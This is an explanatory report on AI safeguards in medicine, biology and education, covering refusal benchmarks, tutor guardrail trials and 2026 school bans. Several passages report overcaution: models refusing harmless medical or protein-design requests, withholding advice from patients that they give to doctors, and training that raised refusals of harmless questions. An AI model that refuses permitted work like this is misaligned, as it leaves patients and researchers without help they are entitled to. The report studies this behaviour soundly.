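Models can also refuse too little. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models false medical evidence and found no refusals in a sample of 1,600 answers, even to potentially hazardous questions. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on instructions for a health-care robot. On average, the models refused 11.9% of harmless instructions. Those that best resisted harmful instructions were mostly no more likely to refuse harmless ones.

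### What the answer leaves out

A model can give a long answer and still omit a test that would have saved the patient. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured such errors using 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, along with 1,000 variants. Specialists and other doctors rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a scan or starting a drug. A model made an error if it recommended a harmful action or left out a needed one. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors who rated the action judged the possible harm severe.

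In the paper's July 2026 revision, the advice of individual models could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Tools that searched medical sources before answering did better than general models.

Wu and colleagues don't attribute the omissions to safety training, and some of their results point to other causes. General models improved when the prompt encouraged complete answers, so brevity may have been part of the problem. Many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a model might not have treated as part of the question. The automated grader also often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it.

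Doing nothing in every case could have caused severe harm in 37% of them, a higher rate than for any of the models. The study also randomly varied whether 101 generalist doctors could use AI on the cases. The doctors wrote better plans when they could use it, although they often left out good suggestions it had made. The cases were test exercises, so the study doesn't show that patients would have recovered better.

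Gringras looked more directly for the effects of caution. The study gave six models 60 medical scenarios, including 22 pairs in which the same problem came once from a patient and once from a doctor. In one pair, a patient had ten days of a sedative left and no doctor willing to prescribe more, and stopping suddenly could cause seizures. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, though it warned of the danger and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription. It did give a schedule to a psychiatrist who asked about the same problem.

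When a patient asked, models supplied 69% of the needed actions that might trigger safety training, compared with 82% when a doctor asked. For other needed actions, the figures were 71% for patients and 73% for doctors. We would expect this pattern if training had taught models to withhold some advice from patients. But the paired questions also differed in wording and some clinical details, and the scenarios deliberately set safety against helpfulness. Withholding can also be right. No guideline supported the ten-day schedule, and a patient would be in more danger following it alone than with a psychiatrist watching for withdrawal.

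Gringras predicted that models with more safety training would show a larger gap between patients and doctors. The data didn't support this, but a comparison of five models could detect only a very strong link. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because when the main grader, Claude Opus 4.6, found a harmful omission, a second AI grader found none 87% of the time.

### Can repeated training improve both safety and helpfulness?

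In *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*, Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers could make health assistants safer after release without making them refuse too much. They used four small models. Three were general-purpose, two from Meta and one from Mistral, and the fourth, Meditron, had extra training on medical texts. The test prompts ranged from harmless questions to requests for help with fraud or other serious wrongdoing.

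In each cycle, the model answered the training questions, and a judge labelled every answer as an acceptance, a cautious reply or a refusal. In the main experiment, the model judged its own answers. The researchers then trained it with two methods. One learns from single answers marked good or bad, and the other from pairs in which one answer is better. They kept whichever version scored higher on this measure:

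0.6 × safety score + 0.4 × (1 − share of harmless questions refused or answered with caution)

The table shows the versions they kept after the first and fifth cycles, as graded by the models themselves.

| Model | Safety score, cycle 1 | Safety score, cycle 5 | Harmless questions refused or hedged, cycle 1 | Harmless questions refused or hedged, cycle 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.65 | 0.84 | 8% | 14% |
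| Llama-8B | 0.72 | 0.70 | 20% | 74% |
| Meditron-8B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 61% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.48 | 0.54 | 2% | 0% |

The same method had very different effects across models. Llama-3B became much safer but modestly less helpful, while Llama-8B became far less helpful and no safer. Mistral improved slightly on both measures but remained the least safe.

Meditron's results show how a safety score can mislead. On a separate test set, the model's score rose from 0.57 to 0.81 after one training cycle, but the share of harmless questions it refused or hedged on rose from 17% to 79%. About 78% of the test questions were harmful to some degree, so a model that refused every question would have scored about 0.78. Most of Meditron's apparent gain could therefore have come from refusing almost every question.

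Llama-8B was already too cautious when it judged harmless questions, and training it on its own judgements made this worse. Using other models as judges partly corrected Meditron's excessive refusals, although those models had their own biases. The choice of judge can therefore determine whether safety and helpfulness both improve. These were small models answering artificial questions, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the most capable systems.

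The weight of 0.6 is also a policy choice. Nghiem and colleagues suggest that wrongful refusals matter more in an assistant that helps patients decide where to seek care, while a tool that advises doctors on treatment should almost never comply with an unsafe request.

### Is alignment a precondition for medical AI?

Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026), in *Alignment Plausibility*, argue that developers should have to show why people can trust their medical AI systems. Their main concern is mental health. Commercial pressure favours chatbots that keep people talking, but good therapy sometimes requires challenging a patient or withholding reassurance. A chatbot might encourage dependency over months without sending a single message that a filter would catch.

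Williams and colleagues base their proposal on how society makes human therapists safe. Professional codes set out a therapist's values, training instils them, and supervisors watch for problems afterwards. Similarly, an AI developer would write down specific clinical values, train the model to follow them, and monitor conversations over time for gradual harm. Their term "alignment plausibility" means a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that these three levels together make good outcomes likely. They compare it to the biological explanation a company gives for why its medical product should work.

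They say all three levels are necessary to support the case for trust, and together are sufficient. No outcome data support this argument, and earlier evidence counts against a stronger claim that patients can't benefit without all three. Reviewers judged care at the Kenyan clinics to be better with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. A trial can show that a product helps even if nobody can explain how its maker instilled the right values, just as doctors used lithium for bipolar disorder long before anyone understood how it worked.

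The argument is stronger for a chatbot that treats people without supervision. A trial of one version is weak evidence about the next, as Tessa's users discovered, and a short trial can't detect dependency that takes a year to develop. Stated values and continued monitoring may be the only way to know whether such a chatbot is still safe. They would then be necessary for justified trust, though not for every benefit.

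Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the science of measuring alignment is far less mature than the biology behind drugs and devices. If the standard were compulsory now, a strict regulator might have to reject every product, and a lenient one might accept a well-written document in place of evidence. Williams's team proposes the standard as a deliberate aspiration that should become more demanding as the science improves. On present evidence, it makes more sense to add the standard to clinical trials than to replace them with it.

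### Do safeguards against biological weapons block legitimate research?

Some biological knowledge that helps researchers develop medicines could also help someone cause an epidemic. Developers therefore add filters and train models to refuse dangerous requests. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 52 models distinguish the two uses. Most answered more than 98% of the harmless biology questions. The strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered 76% and 79%, and most of the questions they refused bordered on dangerous topics.

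Models that refused more of the risky requests generally refused more of the harmless ones too, but not always. When Marshall and colleagues retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro some weeks later, it refused 73.5% of the risky requests, up from 45.5%, but answered almost exactly as many harmless ones as before.

Models can refuse harmless requests for practical design work much more often. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a study by employees of the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, asked 19 models for help with protein design, which researchers use to develop new drugs. Each task came in versions that differed only in how dangerous the target protein was. For ordinary human proteins, the models' refusal rates ranged from 0% to 91.5%. GPT-5.5 refused 58% of these requests, but it answered at least about 98% of the harmless questions in the test by Marshall and colleagues,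 which were often more conceptual.

Stricter safeguards did not always block more of the dangerous requests. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33% of the harmless design requests and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 77%, but both refused every request in the riskiest group. Grok 4.20 refused only 3% of the harmless requests and 82% of the riskiest.

Neither study counted real scientists whose work a model had blocked. A researcher who gets a refusal can often try another model and may lose only a few minutes. Refusals are more disruptive in an automated project where the AI runs one tool after another, because a single refusal can stop the whole job.

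### Could vetted scientists have wider access?

A filter usually can't verify who sent a request. Marshall and colleagues propose that models answer ordinary biology questions for everyone, restrict sensitive research topics to verified scientists, and refuse the most dangerous requests from almost everyone. A verified vaccine researcher could then get help that a model should deny to an anonymous user. Checking identity would also be more reliable than trusting a user who claims to be a doctor.

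This scheme is a proposal, and the study doesn't test whether it would speed up research or stop misuse. Verification might be easy for a large university but slow for a small company or a hospital in a poor country. It would also be a bad way to fix Fable 5's refusals, since a medical student shouldn't have to prove their identity to ask an exam question.

### Did the June 2026 withdrawal affect patients?

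Governments can also restrict a whole model. The October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, in the legal publication Lawfare, reports that the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. Okonkwo and colleagues also give 1 July as the date when public access to Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June, was restored.

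No published study has documented effects on patients, doctors or medical researchers. Any effects were probably small, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and hospitals had hardly had time to start relying on it. Users who switched to Opus 4.8 may even have received more answers, since it got 95% of the licensing exam questions right overall, compared with 80% for Fable 5. A sudden withdrawal could do far more harm if hospitals had built the model into their daily work, especially if they had no tested replacement.

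## Do guardrails on AI tutors help or hinder learning?

Researchers can test guardrails on AI tutors directly by randomly assigning pupils to tutors with or without them. In the best-known trial, pupils who used a plain chatbot did worse on the exam than classmates who had only books. Pupils who used a tutor built to give hints avoided that harm, but they did no better than the classmates with books. Other purpose-built tutors have raised scores in trials, though few of those trials show how much of the gain came from the guardrails.

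### A plain chatbot against a tutor that gives hints

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two maths tutors built on OpenAI's GPT-4 at a large secondary school in Turkey. The journal PNAS published the study in 2025, and an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the method in detail. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions during the autumn term of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam on very similar problems without books or laptops.

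The three groups differed only in what they could use during the practice period. One had course books and notes. Another also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions to ask for the pupil's own work first, give hints gradually and never reveal the full solution.

| | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
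| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot (GPT Base) | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutor that gives hints (GPT Tutor) | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Each AI group's score is the average of the group with books plus the estimated effect of the tool. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores almost unchanged. Its true effect on the exam could plausibly be anything from a loss of three percentage points to a gain of two, so the trial rules out a large effect in either direction.

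### Why did exam scores fall?

Pupils using GPT Base most often just asked for the answer. Practice counted towards their grades, which gave them a reason to copy answers. By the time they took the exam, they had solved fewer problems themselves.

Two findings suggest that pupils copied the chatbot's answers. It could instead have taught them wrong methods, since it solved the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time, but Bastani and colleagues found no evidence that pupils did worse in the exam on the types of problem where the chatbot's reasoning tended to be faulty. The chatbot's arithmetic errors also lowered practice scores by about as much as its errors in method, although pupils who followed the working should have caught the arithmetic errors more easily.

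Pupils who used GPT Base didn't notice that they had learned less than the others, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had. A school that chose a tutor by asking pupils how much it helped could easily choose badly.

GPT Tutor's instructions, unlike GPT Base's, also included the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes, so the trial did not test the hints alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) rightly describes the result as suggesting, but not establishing, that a tutor's design can prevent the harm.

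### Do restrictions help in other trials?

Unrestricted AI doesn't always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI straight afterwards. Some of them broke the rules during that test, which may account for part of the gain. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, they were still 3.9 points ahead, although a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

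Contractor and Reyes explain such results with a model in which AI can make study more productive by explaining things, or remove a reason to study by doing the work. Of the students who used AI, 61% used it only for help such as explanations and feedback, and 9% used it only to do the work for them. This 9% handed in much better essays, but had no advantage a week later when they wrote without AI. That group had only about seven students, so the comparison is weak on its own.

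If the model is right, a guardrail should help learning when it stops pupils from handing their work to the AI, and harm it when it also blocks useful explanations. The table uses figures from Contractor and Reyes to show trials that compared freer use of AI with more restricted or guided use. Effects are in standard deviations (SD), and a gain of 0.25 SD would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

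| Learners and subject | Restriction or guidance | Effect on test scores without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish secondary pupils, maths | Hints, not answers, plus teachers' notes | +0.18 SD |
| Undergraduates, construction engineering | A structured sequence of prompts | +0.78 SD |
| Secondary pupils, reading | Pupils had to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 SD |
| Munich students, programming | A step-by-step tutor in place of ChatGPT | −0.06 SD |
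| Nottingham students, Esperanto | Brief written advice on using AI to learn | −0.16 SD |
| Berlin students, economics | No AI for the first ten minutes | −0.21 SD |

The three negative figures are differences between the two AI groups in each trial, and all could be due to chance. In Munich, students with plain ChatGPT learned about as much as students with no AI, so there was no harm for a guardrail to prevent. In Berlin, free use of a tutor based on the textbook raised scores by 0.34 SD, and making students wait may have reduced that benefit, much as over-refusal can in medicine.

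Only the Turkish and Munich trials compared a plain chatbot with a tutor built to limit its help. The other trials mostly changed what students had to do, which a teacher could arrange without special software. Guardrails can also fail. *EduGuard* (2026) tested programming tutors and found that two of them, one built to teach by asking questions, gave away answers in 23% and 25% of cases. A trial of such a tutor would underestimate the effect a reliable guardrail could have.

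### Tutors that raised scores

Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 randomised trials that compared students who had AI with students who didn't, and tested both groups without it. The average gain was 0.19 SD, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29. The median effect in a large collection of education trials is 0.10 SD, and the effect of structured human tutoring is about 0.29 SD. The 14 trials include both plain chatbots and designed tutors, so the average doesn't measure the effect of guardrails.

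*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), by Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues, reports some of the largest gains, from a physics course at Harvard University. The trial compared an AI tutor with class lessons on the same material, where students solved problems together and got feedback from the teacher. An earlier version, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, reports that the 194 students learned more than twice as much with the AI, and in less time. Miller and Kestin later described gains approaching a full standard deviation. According to KQED, Kestin gave the tutor the feedback notes he had prepared for class, and it encouraged students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. Good classroom teaching is a demanding comparison, but no group used a plain chatbot, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the guardrail rather than from Kestin's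 notes or from students working at their own pace.

A World Bank programme in Nigeria improved pupils' test scores without a specially restricted tutor. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues report in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* that secondary pupils gained 0.31 SD after six weeks of practising English with Microsoft Copilot, an ordinary chatbot. That figure includes a test of AI and digital skills, which the programme taught directly. Contractor and Reyes put the gain at 0.24 SD in English alone and 0.21 SD in the regular school exam. Teachers guided every session and may have kept pupils on task, as a guardrail is meant to. But the pupils also got 18 hours of extra lessons after school, which would probably have helped them even without AI.

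A trial in Sierra Leone avoided that problem by using AI in ordinary maths periods. Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI (2026), in *Teaching with Gemini*, enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 classes and asked half the classes to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half their lessons for eight weeks. The feature asks questions, and only 2% of its messages gave solutions. Scores rose by 0.26 SD compared with normal teaching, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.49. Teachers in both groups had the same training, but only the AI lessons followed a set plan of pair work and class discussion, which could account for part of the gain.

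In the Sierra Leone trial, pupils who were already good at maths gained most. A pupil one standard deviation (SD) above the average gained an estimated 0.45 SD, while one equally far below it gained 0.06 SD. The LearnLM Team suspects that motivation, reading and digital skills held weaker pupils back. A tutor that answers questions with more questions may also be of little use to pupils who don't know enough to reply.

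Results for older students are also encouraging. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on practice tests for the GRE, an entrance exam for postgraduate study. The AI tutors needed only two sets of instructions, one for planning lessons and one for teaching them. However, "equivalent" means within a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a wide margin for education research. People who choose to prepare for the GRE also have little reason to copy answers.

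These results may not apply to the tutors that schools can buy. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) notes that very few thorough studies have measured how current AI tutors, such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo, affect learning.

### What does it cost to check every message?

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a British trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 who used Eedi's maths platform in five schools. When pupils got a question wrong, one group saw a hint written in advance and the other chatted with a tutor. The platform randomly assigned each chat session to either a person or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. LearnLM had two guardrails. It was instructed not to reveal the answer, and a qualified teacher read everything it wrote and could change it before the pupil saw it.

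| | Correct on trying the same question again | Correct on the first question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a teacher | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of tutoring clearly beat written hints on the repeated question. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next unit is less certain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. Eedi warned that the trial was not definitive proof.

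The teachers approved 76% of LearnLM's 3,617 messages with no more than a trivial edit. A later review found five factual errors and nothing harmful. Most of the teachers' changes concerned teaching, not safety. About 44% of the changes adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had had enough. One teacher said that pupils "just got frustrated, and then they lost complete interest in the question." The teachers were therefore partly making up for an overly rigid guardrail in the software. The trial had no group that used LearnLM unchecked, so nobody knows how much worse those pupils would have done.

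After the trial, six of the tutors took part in a simulation while six others played pupils. A tutor could manage 2.3 chats at once working alone and 3.5 with LearnLM writing the drafts, but each chat took longer with LearnLM. The sessions a tutor could complete in an hour rose 16%, from about 35 to 41, and the cost of each fell from about £1.00 to £0.86. A service running 1,000 sessions an hour would still need about 24 tutors, compared with 28 if they wrote everything themselves.

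The AI accounts for less than half a penny of that 86p. Dropping the human check would cut the cost by more than 99%, and a school system that can't afford or find enough tutors could then offer the service to every pupil. The simulation was small, but the difference is so large that better figures would be unlikely to change the conclusion.

Finding no harmful messages among 3,617 is reassuring but doesn't show that the check is unnecessary. If one message in 1,200 were harmful, a sample of that size would still have about a 5% chance of containing none, and a service that sent a million messages would send more than 800 harmful ones. Instead of checking every message, teachers could check a random sample and any that software flagged as risky. That would cost far less and give a better estimate of how often messages are harmful, but some harmful messages would reach children before anyone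 checked them.

Pupils might also miss the human contact. About a fifth of the teachers' edits changed the tone, and one teacher said that LearnLM couldn't greet a pupil it had already helped. *Research Notes*, from Stanford University's SCALE initiative, also raises the tradeoff between lower cost and personal connection with a tutor.

### Would the results last outside a trial?

Most of these trials were short (four sessions in Turkey, eight weeks in Sierra Leone), so pupils might have worked harder because the technology was new. A meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant link between a study's length and its effect, but that is little evidence about periods longer than researchers have studied. In Sierra Leone, the share of pupils' questions seeking a solution fell from 25% in the first week to 10% in the last (Ghahramani,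 2026, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*). If novelty had been the main reason pupils avoided asking for solutions, the share should have risen.

Longer trials are under way. Eedi's *Launched* announced a 12-week study of an AI tutor with 1,525 pupils in ten British schools, and J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* describes one with about 5,900 pupils that will last the whole 2026–27 school year.

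A harder problem is that pupils outside a trial can close the tutor and open ChatGPT. The Turkish pupils couldn't do this because their laptops blocked other websites and staff watched the room. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a survey in which 46% of science and engineering students used AI as a shortcut to answers, while 54% used it to support their own reasoning.

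Students' own habits may therefore matter as much as the software. In *AI literacy over tool design* (2026), 33 master's students were randomly assigned either to use any AI tool they chose or to use a coach that gave a limited number of hints. In both groups, students who had made their own rules about when to use AI did better. The sample is tiny, and stronger students may be more likely to make such rules, but pupils taught to set their own limits could at least apply them to any chatbot.

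Whether a guardrail helps also depends on what pupils would do without the guarded tutor. In Turkey, pupils with the guarded tutor scored 0.18 SD higher than those with a plain chatbot, but no higher than those with books. A school whose pupils already copy from ChatGPT could therefore gain from offering such a tutor, provided they use it and don't find it so strict that they go back to ChatGPT.

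To avoid this, England's product standards let a tutor show a worked answer after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. That seems sensible given how frustrated the British pupils became, but no trial described here has tested how long a tutor should wait before giving the answer.

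## Do bans, age limits and privacy rules keep useful AI out of schools?

Bans can keep AI tutors out of schools even when those tutors raise scores in trials. In September 2026 New York City barred about two thirds of its public school pupils from using generative AI in class, and Los Angeles barred all of its pupils from using it on school devices. Norway had just introduced a similar ban for children up to 13. These bans remove software that schools chose and can supervise, but they don't cover the chatbots on pupils' own phones, so some of the use probably moves home instead of stopping.

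### Product rules in the EU and England

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned software that infers pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A school may not, for example, use cameras to guess which pupils are bored. The European Commission reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices, so an AI tutor may still respond when a pupil types that they are fed up. Little useful teaching software seems to depend on the banned methods.

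The Act's high-risk uses in education include software used to decide admissions, mark work, assess what level of schooling suits someone or monitor exams for cheating. Makers of these systems were due to meet their duties from 2 August 2026, but the deadline was postponed to December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties can't have removed much from classrooms yet, although some firms may have changed their plans in anticipation.

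Stan (2026), in *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did*, points out that the Act regulates AI used on pupils, not AI used by them. A general chatbot that writes a pupil's essay faces no special duties under the education list, while an AI tutor that also assesses the pupil could count as high-risk. If the duties prove expensive, makers of AI tutors may drop the assessment features or leave the market, and pupils would still have the chatbot.

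England relies on guidance, including product safety standards that cover filtering, security, privacy and a product's effects on pupils' thinking, relationships and mental health. Some standards depend on the company that built the underlying model, but the Department for Education holds the school's supplier responsible for meeting them. That protects schools, but a small supplier may struggle to vouch for a model it didn't build. The department has also opened a consultation on certifying education technology and AI products. Certification could spare each school from repeating the same checks, much as Cohen wants for hospitals.

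### Privacy law and age limits

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, lets a school consent on the parents' behalf if the company uses the data only for education. Under amendments that companies had to follow by April 2026, a company needs separate consent to share a child's data with others for purposes the service doesn't require. The Commission counts training AI among those purposes.

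The other main law, FERPA, restricts what schools with federal funding may disclose from pupils' records. A supplier can use the records without each parent's consent if it does work the school would otherwise do itself and the school keeps direct control of their use. Neither law forbids AI in class, but both give schools a reason to prefer a product with a negotiated contract to a free consumer app. Negotiating that contract takes staff time that a small district may not have.

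Companies also set their own age limits. OpenAI's terms require ChatGPT users to be at least 13, and to have a parent's permission if they are under 18. Anthropic has restricted its consumer app to adults, while Google began opening Gemini to under-13s with parent-managed accounts in 2025. Teachers can't properly assign a service with a minimum age of 13 to a class of ten-year-olds, though children can enter a false date of birth at home.

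Some new state laws put the burden on developers instead. From 1 January 2027, New York State will prohibit a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, when they interact with anyone under 18. California now makes chatbot developers assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). California's new laws also limit children's chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026). Unlike a school's ban, these state laws apply wherever the child uses the chatbot.

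### The school bans of 2026

Most American districts had avoided outright bans, but many tightened their rules as the new school year began. The table compares four of the broadest restrictions.

| Place | Pupils affected | What they may not use | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Ages 6 to 13 | Nearly all generative AI tools | Cautious, supervised use at 14 to 16, and lessons in appropriate use at 17 to 19 |
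| New York City | Nearly 600,000, up to eighth grade (about age 14) | Generative AI that pupils use directly, for one year | Small pilots in high schools, and some exemptions |
| Los Angeles | About 378,000, in all grades | Generative AI on district devices, for one year | Pupils' own devices |
| Florida | Public and charter school pupils | AI teaching tools that pupils use directly, unless a parent opts in | Use with permission |

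eWeek's *Norway Sets Strict AI Limits for Elementary Schools* is the source for the Norwegian age groups, and *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission* (Saunders, 2026) is the source for the Florida rule. Norway's prime minister, facing a broad decline in test scores, argued that AI makes young children more likely to skip important steps in learning (Reuters, *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school*, 2026).

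New York's policy changed several times within a year. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the district proposed in March to leave most decisions about pupils' AI use to individual teachers, withdrew the draft after parents objected, and paused software purchases over the summer. The September moratorium exempts assistive technology for pupils with disabilities, multilingual learners and career courses such as computer science. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons.

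Hagstrom (2026) reports in *Mamdani bans generative AI for students until 9th grade* that Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he had seen no study showing that AI benefits younger pupils. The tutor trials in Turkey, Britain and Nigeria don't refute his claim, because they all enrolled secondary pupils, most of them older than the children the ban covers. They also don't show that a carefully designed reading tutor would harm a seven-year-old. The city is deciding for this age group with very little evidence either way.

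Up to 50,000 high school pupils can join pilots of five tools, but *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) strictly limits their use. Pupils may spend 15 minutes a week on Quill, which supports close reading, and 20 minutes on Edia, a maths coach. That is 9 and 12 hours over a 36-week school year. The Nigerian pupils whose English improved had 18 hours of lessons in six weeks, so the pilots might show no benefit simply because pupils used the tools so little.

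Schools may also find it hard to enforce a complete ban, because suppliers add AI to programs that schools already use. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, says that switching off generative AI across a district is very difficult and perhaps impossible. In England, a member of Parliament asked whether schools and parents consent before AI features in Google's school software reach primary pupils (Parallel Parliament, *Primary Education*, 2026). Bailey, the minister, replied that schools should carefully weigh the benefits and risks of any use by pupils.

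### Did earlier bans stop anyone?

Both American cities had previously blocked ChatGPT, Los Angeles in December 2022, within weeks of its release, and New York in January 2023, on school devices and networks. By May, New York's schools chancellor, David Banks, was ready to "embrace" its potential, and by August Los Angeles was considering looser rules. New York's block therefore delayed official use by about four months. It never covered phones or home computers, so it did little to stop pupils from using ChatGPT for homework, where it can most easily do their work for them.

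Italy's ban was harder to get around because it covered the whole country. At the end of March 2023 the national privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because ChatGPT had no way to keep young children out. OpenAI blocked Italian users. The ban led it to add an age check and clearer privacy information, and it restored the service four weeks later.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Their 2023 paper compared more than 8,000 users in Italy and other European countries. Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while interest in tools for getting round internet blocks rose. In a later analysis of over 36,000 users, less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive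 on routine tasks. The two results are hard to reconcile, and professional programmers have more skill and motivation to evade a block than most twelve-year-olds. Still, a ban may not hold for long if it has a simple technical workaround, and losing the tool doesn't always hurt beginners.

Pupils' use of AI has kept growing under varied school policies. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American teenagers who had used ChatGPT for schoolwork rose from 13% in 2023 to 26% in 2024. By autumn 2025, 64% used chatbots for some purpose, and about three in ten used them daily. These figures don't isolate the effect of bans, but they show that many pupils already have another way to reach AI when a school blocks it.

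### Who loses access?

Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*, observes that pupils blocked from ChatGPT on school devices can still open it on their own devices. Pupils whose only computer belongs to the school don't have that option, so the ban is likely to widen the gap in access to AI between richer and poorer pupils. The effect on learning depends on how the pupils with access use it. If they mostly copy answers, as many Turkish pupils did with the plain chatbot, the pupils without access may learn more.

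Bans can also remove the more controlled products. More than 38 classroom programs in New York have been removed or are losing their AI features, according to *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026). One of them is Amira, which listens to children read aloud and helps when they stumble. New York also blocks ChatGPT and Claude at school, but a child who asks ChatGPT for help at home replaces a program that makes them practise with one that will readily do the work for them. The same problem arose in mental health when Woebot closed.

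This argument is weaker for the youngest children. A six-year-old is less likely to have a phone or to seek out a chatbot for reading practice, so a school ban may mean they use no AI at all. The ban also protects the hours in which children learn to read and write, even if they use AI at home.

Permission rules can limit access to AI less directly. Florida's pupils have no access until a parent agrees, so a child can miss out because a parent never returned a form. California chose the opposite default for school laptops, which families can now refuse (Associated Press, *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media*, 2026).

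### The Los Angeles chatbot that lasted three months

In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched Ed, a chatbot depicted as a smiling sun. It ran on a portal meant to combine pupils' grades, assignments and records. The superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, told families that no other technology could deliver in "real time" on its promise of personal learning, as quoted in The Markup's *California's Two Biggest School Districts Botched AI Deals* (2024).

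The district withdrew the chatbot, Ed, on 14 June, after paying its developer, AllHere, $3 million (Los Angeles Times, *LAUSD’s highly touted AI chatbot to help students fails to deliver*, 2024). AllHere had run short of money and furloughed most of its staff. According to LA School Report, officials said they took Ed offline because nobody from the company was left to supervise it. A former AllHere engineer alleged that the system had put pupils' personal data at risk, and the district's inspector general opened an inquiry (Keierleber, *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data*, 2024). AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September 2024, and two months later prosecutors charged its founder with fraud.

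Experts who spoke to Education Week (2024) said the district had not clearly defined the problem Ed was meant to solve. They also criticised the choice of an inexperienced supplier, the overambitious timetable and the inadequate protection of pupils' data. Checks on AllHere's finances and data handling might have caught much of this before launch, but testing the chatbot's answers would not have, because the company collapsed for reasons unrelated to them.

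The money came to less than $8 per pupil, a small sum for such a large district. The lost time may have mattered more, because staff and families had started to rely on the system before it disappeared. The district wouldn't say how many people had used Ed, so outsiders can't judge how much they lost. Officials did at least switch off the unmonitored chatbot because it needed human supervision.

### Estonia gives access and writes rules together

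Estonia's AI Leap is a public-private programme that began in September 2025 with upper secondary pupils and their teachers. It offers pupils free ChatGPT access (Shah, *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program*, 2026) and is developing its own learning application. The programme is now expanding to vocational schools. Its head, Ivo Visak, told a teachers' newspaper that younger pupils already use AI on a massive scale, even though the programme doesn't yet cover them (Õpetajate Leht, *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi*, 2026).

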